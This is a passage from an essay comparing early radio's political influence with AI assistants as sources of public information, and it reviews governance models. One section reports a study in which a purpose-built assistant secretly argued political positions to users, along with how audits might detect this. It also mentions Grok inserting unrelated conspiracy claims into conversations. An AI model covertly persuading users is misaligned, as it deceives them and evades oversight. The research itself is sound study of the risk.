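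The average district had a predicted subscription rate of 18.76 per cent in 1930, and 0.217 × 18.76 is about 4.1 points. Without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote that year instead of 18.2, or roughly 24 seats more than their 107. For March 1933 the calculation is 0.128 × 22.83, or about 2.9 points, and without radio they would have won 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9. Both figures go somewhat beyond the evidence, because even the district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had more than four for every hundred households, and the parties would have campaigned differently in a country with no radio at all.

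Adena and colleagues also estimated what fraction of the listeners who could have changed their minds did so. If each subscription reached four voters, government radio persuaded 36.8 per cent of them not to vote for extremist parties in 1930, while Nazi radio persuaded 9.8 per cent to vote Nazi in 1933. The comparison favours the earlier broadcasts, because it is easier to put people off a party than to win their votes for one. The Nazi campaign was also short and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

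### What 2.9 points were worth

In March 1933 the Nazis won 288 of the 647 seats and the DNVP won 52. Together they had 340, 16 more than the 324 needed for a majority. Each party received one seat for every 60,000 votes. There were about 39.3 million valid votes, so the 2.9 per cent attributed to radio comes to 1.14 million votes, or 19 seats. Without radio, the coalition would have had 321 seats, three short of a majority.

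This result is fragile. It depends on the lost votes going to parties outside the coalition, when some might well have gone to the DNVP. If radio had added 2.5 points instead of 2.9, the coalition would have kept a majority of one, and the true effect could easily differ from the estimate by more than 0.4 points. However, the DNVP also had airtime and might have done worse without it.

Failing to win a majority might not have stopped Hitler. The government arrested Communist leaders before the election and prevented the party's 81 deputies from taking their seats afterwards. Among the remaining 566 deputies, a coalition with 321 seats would still have had a comfortable majority. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, needed two-thirds of the votes and passed by 444 to 94 with the support of the Catholic Centre Party. If 19 of those in favour had voted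 against it, it would still have passed, by 425 to 113. We cannot tell from the voting figures whether losing the election would have made the Centre Party and others less willing to give way, though it might have.

### Doubts about propaganda

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. The historian Clemens Zimmermann thinks such boasts have led later scholars to overestimate how effective Nazi propaganda was. Even Hadamovsky gave most of the credit to party organisation, pointing out that the movement had grown while nearly all of Germany's four thousand newspapers opposed it.

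Hitler's speeches offer another test. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected details of 455 public appearances he made between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Hitler tended to visit populous places where his party stood to gain or lose a seat, so simply comparing visited and unvisited places would mislead. Selb and Munzert therefore matched counties within ten kilometres of a speech with more distant counties that he had been about equally likely to visit, and compared how their votes changed.

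Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of the electorate and hard to distinguish from zero. The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Hindenburg had restricted campaigning to six days and hardly campaigned himself, while Hitler travelled by plane to speak at 21 places. The speeches won Hitler some votes, but far too few to change the result.

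Small effects from speeches are compatible with a larger effect from radio. People chose to attend rallies, and many who went presumably supported Hitler already, whereas a radio talk could reach people who had switched on for the music. In early 1933 listeners also heard no reply on the radio, and the one election where speeches seem to have worked was similarly one-sided. This suggests that control of the channel mattered more than Hitler's oratory. But Selb and Munzert measured what his visits added to a campaign already under way, and voters elsewhere could read about him in a newspaper, so the effects of radio and rallies in the two studies can't be compared directly.

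### Radio under the dictatorship

After the election the Nazis dismissed broadcasting staff they considered unreliable, and by the autumn of 1933 they had complete control. Goebbels had manufacturers produce a cheap receiver. A third of households had a radio in 1934 and nearly two-thirds by 1938. From the start of 1939 stations constantly broadcast the claim that Jews were conspiring against Germany, and during the war it was a crime to listen to foreign stations. The regime used radio this way until its defeat in 1945.

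Elections could no longer measure public opinion, so Adena and colleagues instead counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942. They attribute most of these deportations to denunciations by ordinary Germans. In cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger (a typical-sized difference between cities), letters were 22 per cent more common and deportations were 21 per cent more common. Radio made no clear difference to attacks on synagogues in November 1938, possibly because party officials organised them.

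The effect of radio differed sharply between cities. Among those that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century, the effect on letters and deportations was between 2.6 and 3.8 times the average in cities that had massacred Jews during the Black Death. In cities that had not, a stronger signal went with 45 per cent fewer letters and 28 per cent fewer deportations. The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false learned something about the regime from hearing it, and perhaps became more willing to hide Jews. It would be hard to explain why the broadcasts reduced hostility anywhere if they had only told antisemites that nobody would punish them.

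A medieval pogrom is a very indirect measure of attitudes in the 1930s, and cities that had none may have differed in other ways that affected how people treated their neighbours. Another of the study's estimates implies that radio persuaded 58 per cent of the people who joined the Nazi party between February and May 1933. That share looks too large, because many Germans had practical reasons, such as keeping a job, to join a party that had just taken power.

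Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech help the media to protect a young democracy. Their result for 1930 supports this, although it cannot separate the effect of excluding the Nazis from the effect of the government's own broadcasts. But ministers could exclude the Nazis only because they controlled who spoke on the radio, and Hitler used the same power against everyone else. The Nazis would have needed longer to capture a more dispersed system. It probably would not have resisted for long, since they had closed every independent newspaper by the summer of 1933, but even a short delay could have mattered because the March 1933 election took place only five weeks after Hitler came to power. However, the Nazis might also have found a station in a dispersed system willing to carry them years earlier.

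### The BBC in the General Strike

Britain's government had nearly as much legal power over broadcasting as Germany's, and the general strike of May 1926 gave it a reason to use that power. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) called the strike in support of the coal miners. Printers joined it, so most national newspapers stopped publishing for nine days. The BBC was still a private company, and the government had not yet decided whether to adopt the Crawford Committee's plan.

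The news agencies lifted their usual restrictions, and the BBC broadcast five bulletins a day, beginning at ten in the morning. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was running a government newspaper, the *British Gazette*, and wanted to take over the BBC as well. According to Briggs, he told colleagues that it was "monstrous" not to make the best use of such an instrument. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, preferred to leave the company some independence. The Cabinet did not formally decide against a takeover until 11 May, the day before the strike ended, so Reith worked under the threat of one for almost the whole strike.

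The bulletins were much fairer than Churchill's newspaper. They included TUC statements, speeches by union leaders and summaries of articles in the strikers' paper. Briggs found no fabrication in the bulletins. Strikers listened too, although the TUC had warned its members not to trust the radio. But much of the news came through a government office in the Admiralty, where the minister J. C. C. Davidson also checked the BBC's daily commentary. Headquarters told local stations to broadcast nothing "calculated to extend the area of the strike". Some bulletins wrongly reported that railwaymen in Oxford were returning to work and that the strike in Salisbury had collapsed. The BBC learned of these mistakes but did not correct them on air.

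The BBC also kept Labour politicians off the air. The Labour MP William Graham asked for a Labour speaker on 7 May and again on the 9th, when the Liberal Viscount Grey broadcast an attack on the unions. The next day the party's leader, Ramsay MacDonald, sent Reith a script and offered to change anything he wanted. Reith urged the government to allow the broadcast. The government refused, but would not admit that it was controlling the BBC. Reith complained in his diary that ministers "make me take the onus of turning people down". He had, however, helped Baldwin, who broadcast from Reith's house and used a line Reith had suggested, "I am a man of peace".

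After the strike, Reith told his staff that the BBC had been a national institution and the government had been acting for the people, so the BBC had been on the government's side. He sympathised with neither the mine owners nor the strike. His argument for independence was partly practical. He warned Davidson that if the BBC became a mere mouthpiece, strikers could paralyse the service and people would stop believing what they heard. The Labour politician Ellen Wilkinson thought the BBC had been one-sided and said she felt like asking for her licence fee back.

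The company therefore kept its independence over much of the news, but not over who could speak. An open takeover would at least have shown listeners who was responsible. The company's legal form did little to prevent one, since ministers could have commandeered the stations whenever they liked. Baldwin chose not to. The newspapers were back within days, and Parliament, including the opposition, was still sitting. Briggs believes the bulletins helped the government by calming people and stopping rumours, but nobody has measured their effect on the strike or on later votes.

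### Father Coughlin's network

No official in the United States had the power to keep a popular critic of the government off every station. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics during the Depression. CBS carried him nationally from 1930 but dropped him a year later because he would not moderate his attacks on bankers and politicians. He then bought time from individual stations and built his own network, which had 33 stations by 1936. The Federal Radio Commission had objected to giving a whole station to one creed, but station owners could still sell a preacher an hour of airtime a week.

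Coughlin supported Roosevelt in 1933 but had turned against him by 1936, when he helped found a new party to oppose him. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang 2021) puts Coughlin's audience at 30 million a week and finds that his broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote that year, especially among Catholics. The study compares counties where hills happened to block the signals of Coughlin's stations with counties where they did not, after allowing for distance and transmitter power. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share was about two percentage points lower. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. Most of his stations already carried him when he supported Roosevelt, so he had not chosen them for their opposition to the president.

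Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin's influence seems to have lasted, since the same areas also gave Roosevelt fewer votes in 1944, four years after the broadcasts ended. That may be an effect of the broadcasts, or the comparison may also reflect some other difference between the counties.

These effects are close in size to those Adena and colleagues found in Germany, where a typical difference in radio ownership moved the Nazi vote by one or two percentage points. The measures differ, and Coughlin had years to build an audience while the Nazis had five weeks. But the similarity suggests that a persuasive speaker could do about as much with purchased airtime as a party could with a state monopoly. The American system, however, let others answer. Coughlin could not take Roosevelt, who was also a gifted broadcaster, off the air.

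By the late 1930s Coughlin was openly antisemitic and defended pro-Nazi groups. Broadcasters removed him by acting together. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code under which stations would not sell time for discussing controversial issues. Almost no station would then sell him time, and he went off the air in 1940. In 1942 the government banned his newspaper from the mail, and his church superiors ordered him to give up either politics or the priesthood. Decades later he said that people would have supported him if he had resisted, but that "my church had spoken", according to PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022).

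The code did not name Coughlin. Trade unions also found it hard to buy time under the code, and in 1945 the Federal Communications Commission objected to such blanket refusals to sell it. German ministers had kept the Nazis off the air by order, whereas American owners excluded Coughlin by agreement, and in both countries those excluded had little chance to appeal. The American method was slower and needed many separate companies to cooperate. This made it harder for one government to misuse, but it also left Coughlin with a national audience for most of a decade.

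### Radio and relief money

Radio could change what governments did even without changing how people voted. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, studied a large New Deal relief programme and found that counties with more radio listeners received more money. Poorer counties with higher unemployment also received more, but the effect of radio remained large after he accounted for this.

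*Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg 1999), an earlier draft, sets out the reasoning. Voters who follow the news are more likely to respond to a promise and to punish a cut that hurts them. Suppose a governor can cut relief in either of two equally poor counties, and only one has many radios. Voters in that county are more likely to learn who was responsible for a cut, so cutting relief in the other county is safer for the governor. Politicians who think this way will favour listeners even if no broadcaster takes a side.

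Strömberg's finding concerns who had a radio rather than who ran the stations, but institutions affected who could listen. Eckersley's relay stations, Soviet wired loudspeakers and the American clear channels all extended the audience, but to different people. If Strömberg is right, these institutional choices also influenced who could get help from the government. His evidence is weaker than a comparison based on chance differences in reception, because families chose whether to buy a radio. Counties where many bought one may also have had better-organised voters or stronger local politicians, which his controls may not have captured.

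### Public broadcasting and what people know

Reith believed that a public broadcaster would produce a better-informed public. James Curran and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2009 by comparing news coverage and public knowledge in four countries. Denmark and Finland had strong public television, the United States relied mainly on the market, and Britain was in between. Public-service television gave more attention to public affairs and foreign news, and people knew more about these subjects in countries where it was stronger. The gap in knowledge between advantaged and disadvantaged people was also smaller in those countries. One reason may be that public channels showed news in the middle of the evening, when people who had not planned to watch it would see it.

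A comparison of four countries cannot establish the cause. Denmark and Finland also have less inequality than the United States, and their schools and politics are different. People in small countries also have more reason to follow foreign news. Curran and colleagues thought that such wider conditions mattered more than how the media were organised. Causation could also run the other way, since a public that values serious news may be more willing to pay for a public broadcaster.

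Stuart Soroka and colleagues reduced some of these problems in 2013 by comparing people within each of several countries. They matched otherwise similar viewers of public and commercial news and found that those who watched public news generally knew more about current affairs. The advantage varied between countries and seemed to depend on how independent the broadcaster was in law and how much of its money was public. This is the most direct support for the idea that the form of a public broadcaster matters, not just whether one exists. But matching accounts only for characteristics that a survey records. People who already care about politics may choose the public channel, and they would probably know more whatever they watched.

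Italy offers better evidence of cause, though on a slightly different question. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels reached some Italian towns earlier than others in the early 1980s, when they showed almost nothing but entertainment. Ruben Durante and colleagues found in 2019 that people in towns with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi when he first ran for office in 1994, and that those who had watched as children did worse on tests of literacy and numeracy as adults. The timing of the signal makes it unlikely that viewers' own tastes explain the result. But the study compares more light entertainment with less, so a public broadcaster showing the same programmes might have had the same effect.

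## How closely do AI models that inform the public resemble early radio?

Radio's political effects depended on who was listening, what the stations broadcast and whether anyone could reply. The same questions apply to AI assistants, which directly answer what people ask about news, public affairs and other subjects. These assistants are built on AI models, programs that have learned patterns from huge amounts of text and other data and can write new text on request.

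### How much information comes through AI

The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, has surveyed the same six countries since 2024. In 2026, 51 per cent of people there used an AI assistant every week. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38 per cent had used AI in the past week to get information, up from 24 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2024, while 9 per cent had used it for news. People mostly said they chose AI because it was quick and easy, and only 21 per cent because it was more reliable than other sources.

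Many people also come across AI without looking for it, because search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their links. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 57 per cent of respondents had seen one in the past week. The Pew Research Center report *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77 per cent of American adults see them at least sometimes. The share who often see them rose from 45 to 59 per cent in a year, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026).

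The figures for news are smaller and harder to reconcile. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose worldwide from 7 to 10 per cent, but only 1 per cent of people called chatbots their main source. According to Press Gazette, the same survey found no rise in Britain or the United States. Pew, however, found that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Pew asked later in the year and did not limit its question to weekly use, so both results may be right. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share who used them for the elections at 8 per cent.

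### Sources and mistakes

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's search summaries to test which news outlets they rely on (*Revealed*, 2026). ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58 per cent of its answers and never used the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet. Gemini never used the BBC either, but Perplexity did in 36 per cent of its answers. Google produced summaries for only 61 of the questions, and about 32 of those drew on the BBC. This was a small test in one country, so the BBC's absence from two assistants' answers matters more than the exact percentages.

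Business arrangements explain part of this pattern. The *Guardian* has a licensing agreement with an AI company, while the BBC tries to block AI companies from using its work. ChatGPT still answers questions about BBC reporting using other outlets' accounts, according to IPPR's *Levelling the playing field*.

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants' accuracy. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, as MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent contained major inaccuracies. The 45 per cent therefore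 includes answers without major inaccuracies. The judges worked for organisations that compete with assistants for the public's attention, and AI companies have since replaced many of the models tested.

Newer tests are more favourable. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated information as current, and some changed their answers from one day to the next.

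The American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). That is a concern because far more people see the summaries than ask a chatbot for news. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) also describes chatbots that got the facts right but misled by leaving out context in ways that made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

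### How persuasive assistants are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, one of 19 models was told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a percentage point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

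In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI also led British adults to act, for example by signing a real petition. But in both studies the researchers recruited people to have a political conversation, which ordinary users may never start.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 Americans were paid to use an assistant built for the study for everyday tasks. For some, the assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a broader measure of attitudes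 did show a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support for that payment by 21 points.

The secret campaign had few chances to raise its subject, and it did little to persuade the people it reached. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Among those who did see its arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings saw the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. Coughlin and the Nazis could choose their subjects and speak about them at length, whereas an assistant mostly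 talks about what its user brings up. However, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant restrained instructions, and a company willing to be noticed could go further.

### Radio and AI compared

| | Early radio | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Frequencies | Computing power, data and skilled staff |
| Cost of entry | More than $150,000 to build a good American station in 1925 | Very high for a leading model, low for a product built on an existing one |
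| Speakers and audience | A few speakers, with the same programme for everyone | A few widely used models, with a separate answer for each user |
| Reach | Mostly national | Mostly global |
| Who pays | Set makers at first, then advertisers, listeners or the state | Subscribers, advertisers and investors |
| Pace of change | About eight years from KDKA's first broadcasts to General Order 40 | Weekly use for information more than tripled in two years |

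Radio channels were scarce in a different way from the chips and staff that AI companies need. If two nearby stations use the same frequency, listeners may hear neither, but two AI assistants can run at the same time without interfering with each other. A company that buys up computer chips may make them more expensive for its rivals, but the supply of chips can grow, while the broadcast band had a fixed number of channels until governments widened it. Interference, the strongest technical reason for licensing transmitters, therefore does not apply to AI. Scarce chips and staff may still leave the market with only a few large companies, but that is a question of competition.

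People can build an AI assistant cheaply if they don't train the model themselves. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, three political scientists used two existing models to build an assistant with web search and voice input, but they paid people to use it. In the 1920s, a small organisation could also afford a weak transmitter but had more trouble finding money and an audience.

Broadcasters chose what everyone in their audience heard, whereas assistants give each user something different. But a fault in one widely used model can still affect millions of answers. The IPPR test suggests that an assistant can also narrow the range of sources behind those answers, even when the answers are worded differently.

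A government may have little control over a service based abroad, as Britain found with Radio Luxembourg. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a recent version of this problem, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders identified. A global product may also fail to account for local differences. Full Fact found chatbots presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

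AI is in one way easier to fund than early radio, because a company can require an account and limit free use, whereas stations could not cut off listeners who had not paid. But every AI answer uses computing power, while an extra listener cost a station nothing. Appel (2024) found in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that the leading AI companies at the time favoured free basic services with paid upgrades, while most social media companies relied on advertising. Google's AI summaries, however, appear in a search engine funded by advertising.

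News publishers are now the ones who have trouble charging. According to IPPR, Google users are almost half as likely to click on a news link when a summary appears. Publishers expect to lose 43 per cent of their search traffic within three years. British newspapers had a similar fear in the 1920s and won limits on broadcast news.

AI products also change faster than transmitters did. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o released nearly eight months apart. The later one was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, although the two were the same size and differed only in the final stages of training. A test of an assistant may therefore be out of date within months, whereas a regulator who inspected a station's transmitter in 1927 could assume it would work much the same way the next year.

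### Answers that only one person sees

In 1926, when the BBC wrongly reported that railwaymen in Oxford were returning to work, anyone there with a receiver could hear the mistake. Labour politicians could also tell that nobody from their party had replied to Grey. A newspaper, a rival politician and a member of the public could all complain about the same broadcast because they had all heard the same words.

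An AI assistant answers one person, who usually asked because they did not know. That person may be unable to recognise a mistake and cannot see what other people were told. Pew found that 57 per cent of those who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*), but the survey did not check whether they were right.

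Omissions are even harder to notice. When a social media company deletes a post, its author can usually tell. Appel points out that an AI company can train a model to avoid a subject, so the user never sees what the model left out. An EBU executive quoted in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) complained that assistants also make bylines and editorial principles "invisible to audiences".

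Radio stations knew little about their listeners, but the public could hear everything they broadcast. AI nearly reverses this, because a company can analyse its users' conversations, while outsiders see only a few. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, studied 250,000 American conversations from one week in September 2026 and found that about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting. Researchers without that access have to use conversations that people agreed to release. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also describes measuring its model's political bias. Such tests are useful, but outsiders need to be able to repeat them.

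Outsiders can question an assistant themselves, as Full Fact does, and Velez and colleagues think that such audits could expose secret persuasion. As a rough estimate from their figures, if an assistant plants an argument in 3.4 per cent of conversations, an auditor who holds 100 typical conversations has about a 97 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But if the company does this to only one user in a hundred, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The auditor would also have to recognise the argument as planted, since an honest assistant might mention basic income too.

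Crude manipulation is easier to catch. In May 2025 the assistant Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people soon noticed. Even the restrained assistant in the field experiment seemed slightly more biased to its users than the ordinary one. Users can also save a written answer, while few listeners in the 1920s could record a broadcast. Private answers can therefore be inspected, but somebody has to organise the checking that once happened through ordinary listening. The EBU (2025) has called for continuing independent monitoring for this reason.

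### One model with many uses

Radio also had many uses, but governments could usually separate them. A ship and a broadcaster used different frequencies under different licences, so a rule about fair political coverage never applied to a distress call. By contrast, an AI model can explain a ballot measure and then correct a spreadsheet in the same conversation.

Politics is a small part of what people ask AI models about. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them, including practical requests such as help with an official form or a complaint to a public agency. People asked for information or help with a document far more often than they gave an opinion. The conversations came from public services and shared links, so they may not represent all users, and the political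 share varied considerably between services.

This makes it hard to apply a broadcaster's duties to AI assistants. Suppose a law required assistants to treat political questions impartially. The duty would make sense when somebody wanted a ballot measure explained, but not when they wanted help writing a one-sided letter to a member of parliament. Both requests are political, and the same person might make them a minute apart. A rule limited to news would be simpler, but it would not cover most of the people who use AI for information without thinking of it as news.

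Rules about information would also not stop an AI model from helping someone break into a computer system. Conversely, Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by how much harm they could do, pays too little attention to AI's gradual influence on public debate. The history of radio is therefore relevant to the part of AI policy that concerns public information, and a country could organise that part well while handling the rest badly.

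### Is social media or search a better comparison?

Abiri sees AI assistants as the next step after search engines and social media. In his view, all three depend on data and algorithms, and a few global companies control them. He warns that treating AI as entirely new could repeat the mistake of leaving the earlier services unregulated for decades.

Appel's comparison of features gives this view some support. AI and social media share 12 of the 21 features she lists, including personalisation, the recording of what users do and algorithms that outsiders cannot easily understand, none of which radio had. But radio resembles AI on about five of the nine features on which AI differs from social media. For example, neither radio nor AI connects users with one another, and both select content before the audience receives it. This count treats all features as equally important, although some matter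 more than others.

An AI assistant composes its own answers, as a broadcaster produces its own programmes, whereas social media companies mainly distribute what other people write. American law protects those companies from most claims over their users' posts. Appel notes that liability for harm caused by AI remains uncertain, so the comparison with broadcasting does not settle who should be held responsible for an assistant's false statement.

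Search is the closest comparison for many everyday uses of AI models, and it now includes AI summaries. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes. But a summary leaves people much less choice between sources than a list of links does. Social media remains a much larger source of news than chatbots. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of people across 48 markets use social media and video networks for news.

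Social media and search are better comparisons than radio for studying personalised services run by global companies. They are less useful for comparing institutions, because in most democracies both are dominated by a few private companies, most of which depend on advertising. No large social network is run like the BBC, and no country has one shared by associations, as Dutch radio was. Early radio offers that institutional variety, although its technology is less similar to AI.

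### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify these open-weight models. If many organisations can do this without interfering with one another, the argument from scarce frequencies gives a government no reason to ration assistants.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that small open models can compete in persuasion. They had Llama 3.1 8B write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points, about the same as GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o took an estimated 50 times as much computing to train. However, the small model did not achieve this alone, because the model that chose the replies was a version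 of GPT-4o. The result also doesn't show whether a small model can report the news accurately.

Some kinds of scarcity remain even when a model's weights are open. An organisation still needs computers to serve a large public, access to current news and a way to attract users. The best-known assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on closed models, and Google can show its AI summaries to people who never chose an assistant. Publishers can also sell their reporting to one AI company and refuse it to another. An open model could therefore give people an alternative that few of them use.

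Open weights also make supervision harder, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas the Federal Radio Commission could take away a station's licence. Scarcity was only one reason for broadcasting law. Selborne worried about national defence before broadcasting existed, and some American lawmakers feared that a few owners would gain too much influence over voters. Open-weight models weaken the concern about owners' influence only if people use them.

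## What does the radio record say about the forms now proposed for AI?

AI assistants do not interfere with one another as radio stations can, so governments have no reason to ration them on that basis. Any public role in running them needs another justification, such as the worry that a few owners could influence voters. Five forms were in use or under discussion by late 2026, and each resembles something a country tried with radio. Six American companies have promised to let outsiders check their safety work. Writers in Britain and Canada have proposed public bodies to build AI models, and Swiss universities have already built a public model called Apertus. Governments and donors give non-profit developers computing time. Some British campaigners want the public to own its media through mutual societies. The Chinese government limits the answers that private companies' models may give.

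| Form and example | Who pays | Who appoints the managers | Who can change the answers | When it is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies with public duties: the American signatories | Customers, advertisers and investors | Owners and boards | The company, and to some extent businesses that build on its models | No fixed date |
| Public body: Apertus | Swiss public institutions, with help from companies | Two universities and a supercomputing centre | The developers, and anyone who runs their own copy | With Switzerland's four-year research budget |
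| Public body: the proposed British AI Corporation | The state at first, then mainly users | Undecided | The corporation, under a charter | Undecided |
| Public body: the proposed CanGPT | Undecided | The Canadian cabinet, if the CBC ran it | The public body, within limits set democratically | Undecided |
| Reserved share: computing time for non-profits | Governments and donors | Each non-profit | Each non-profit | When a grant or allocation ends |
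| Associations: no large example yet | Members | Members, through elected boards | Each association | At members' meetings |
| State control: China | Customers and investors | Mostly private owners | The companies, under state rules | Whenever the regulator chooses |

### Private companies with public duties

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its own models, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. The checks cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not how an assistant should answer a question about an election.

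The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Mascellino reports that Trump also said AI firms should police themselves.

The closest radio counterpart is Hoover's series of conferences, where companies agreed to rules he had no power to enforce. Those rules held until Zenith broke them and a court sided with the company. The interference that followed pushed Congress to pass a law within a year. If an AI company quietly dropped an audit, its rivals' assistants would keep working normally, so Congress would feel much less pressure to act. However, the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

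Government checks on new models are also voluntary, and partly secret. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department evaluate their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the federal framework for such reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Federal Radio Commission also prepared General Order 40 largely in unpublicised meetings with the industry, but it published the order.

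Officials have used other means to influence what models tell people. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy language models only if they were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. That month Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from four AI companies because chatbots had ranked Trump last among five presidents on antisemitism. The federal order covers only what the government buys, but a company that sells much the same model to everyone has a reason to train it to one standard.

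The licensing system of 1927 gave officials a stronger hold over stations. The Radio Act forbade censorship, yet in 1931 the commission refused to renew the licence of Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles preacher who used his station to attack local officials, Catholics and Jews. A court of appeals upheld the decision, reasoning that the commission had not blocked any of his broadcasts in advance. AI companies have no such licence, and American courts would probably be less tolerant of one, since they accepted control of radio partly because channels were scarce. However, Shuler had a hearing, written reasons and an appeal, whereas a company that adjusts its model to keep a government contract may leave no public record.

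AI companies also write rules for their own models. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Under both, models should give balanced answers on contested political questions by default, but businesses that build on the models can change some defaults. The operator of a debating website, for example, can ask for one-sided arguments. The companies use these documents in training, so the rules affect the product more directly than a code posted in a radio studio.

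The broadcasters' code of 1939 could keep Coughlin off the air because nearly all stations followed it. AI companies each have their own rules, so a user who can't get an argument from one assistant may get it from another. The television code of 1952 was weaker, since a station that broke it risked losing only an on-screen seal. But the code also gave officials an indirect way to influence programmes. In 1975, under pressure from the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, broadcasters added a rule that early-evening programmes should suit families. A judge ruled the next year that this pressure had violated free speech, though a higher court later set the ruling aside on jurisdictional grounds.

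Officials could put the same kind of pressure on an AI company, which can rewrite its rules without asking anyone. Publishing the rules gives some protection, because outsiders can compare versions and test whether a model follows the rules. But outsiders would miss any instructions the company kept private.

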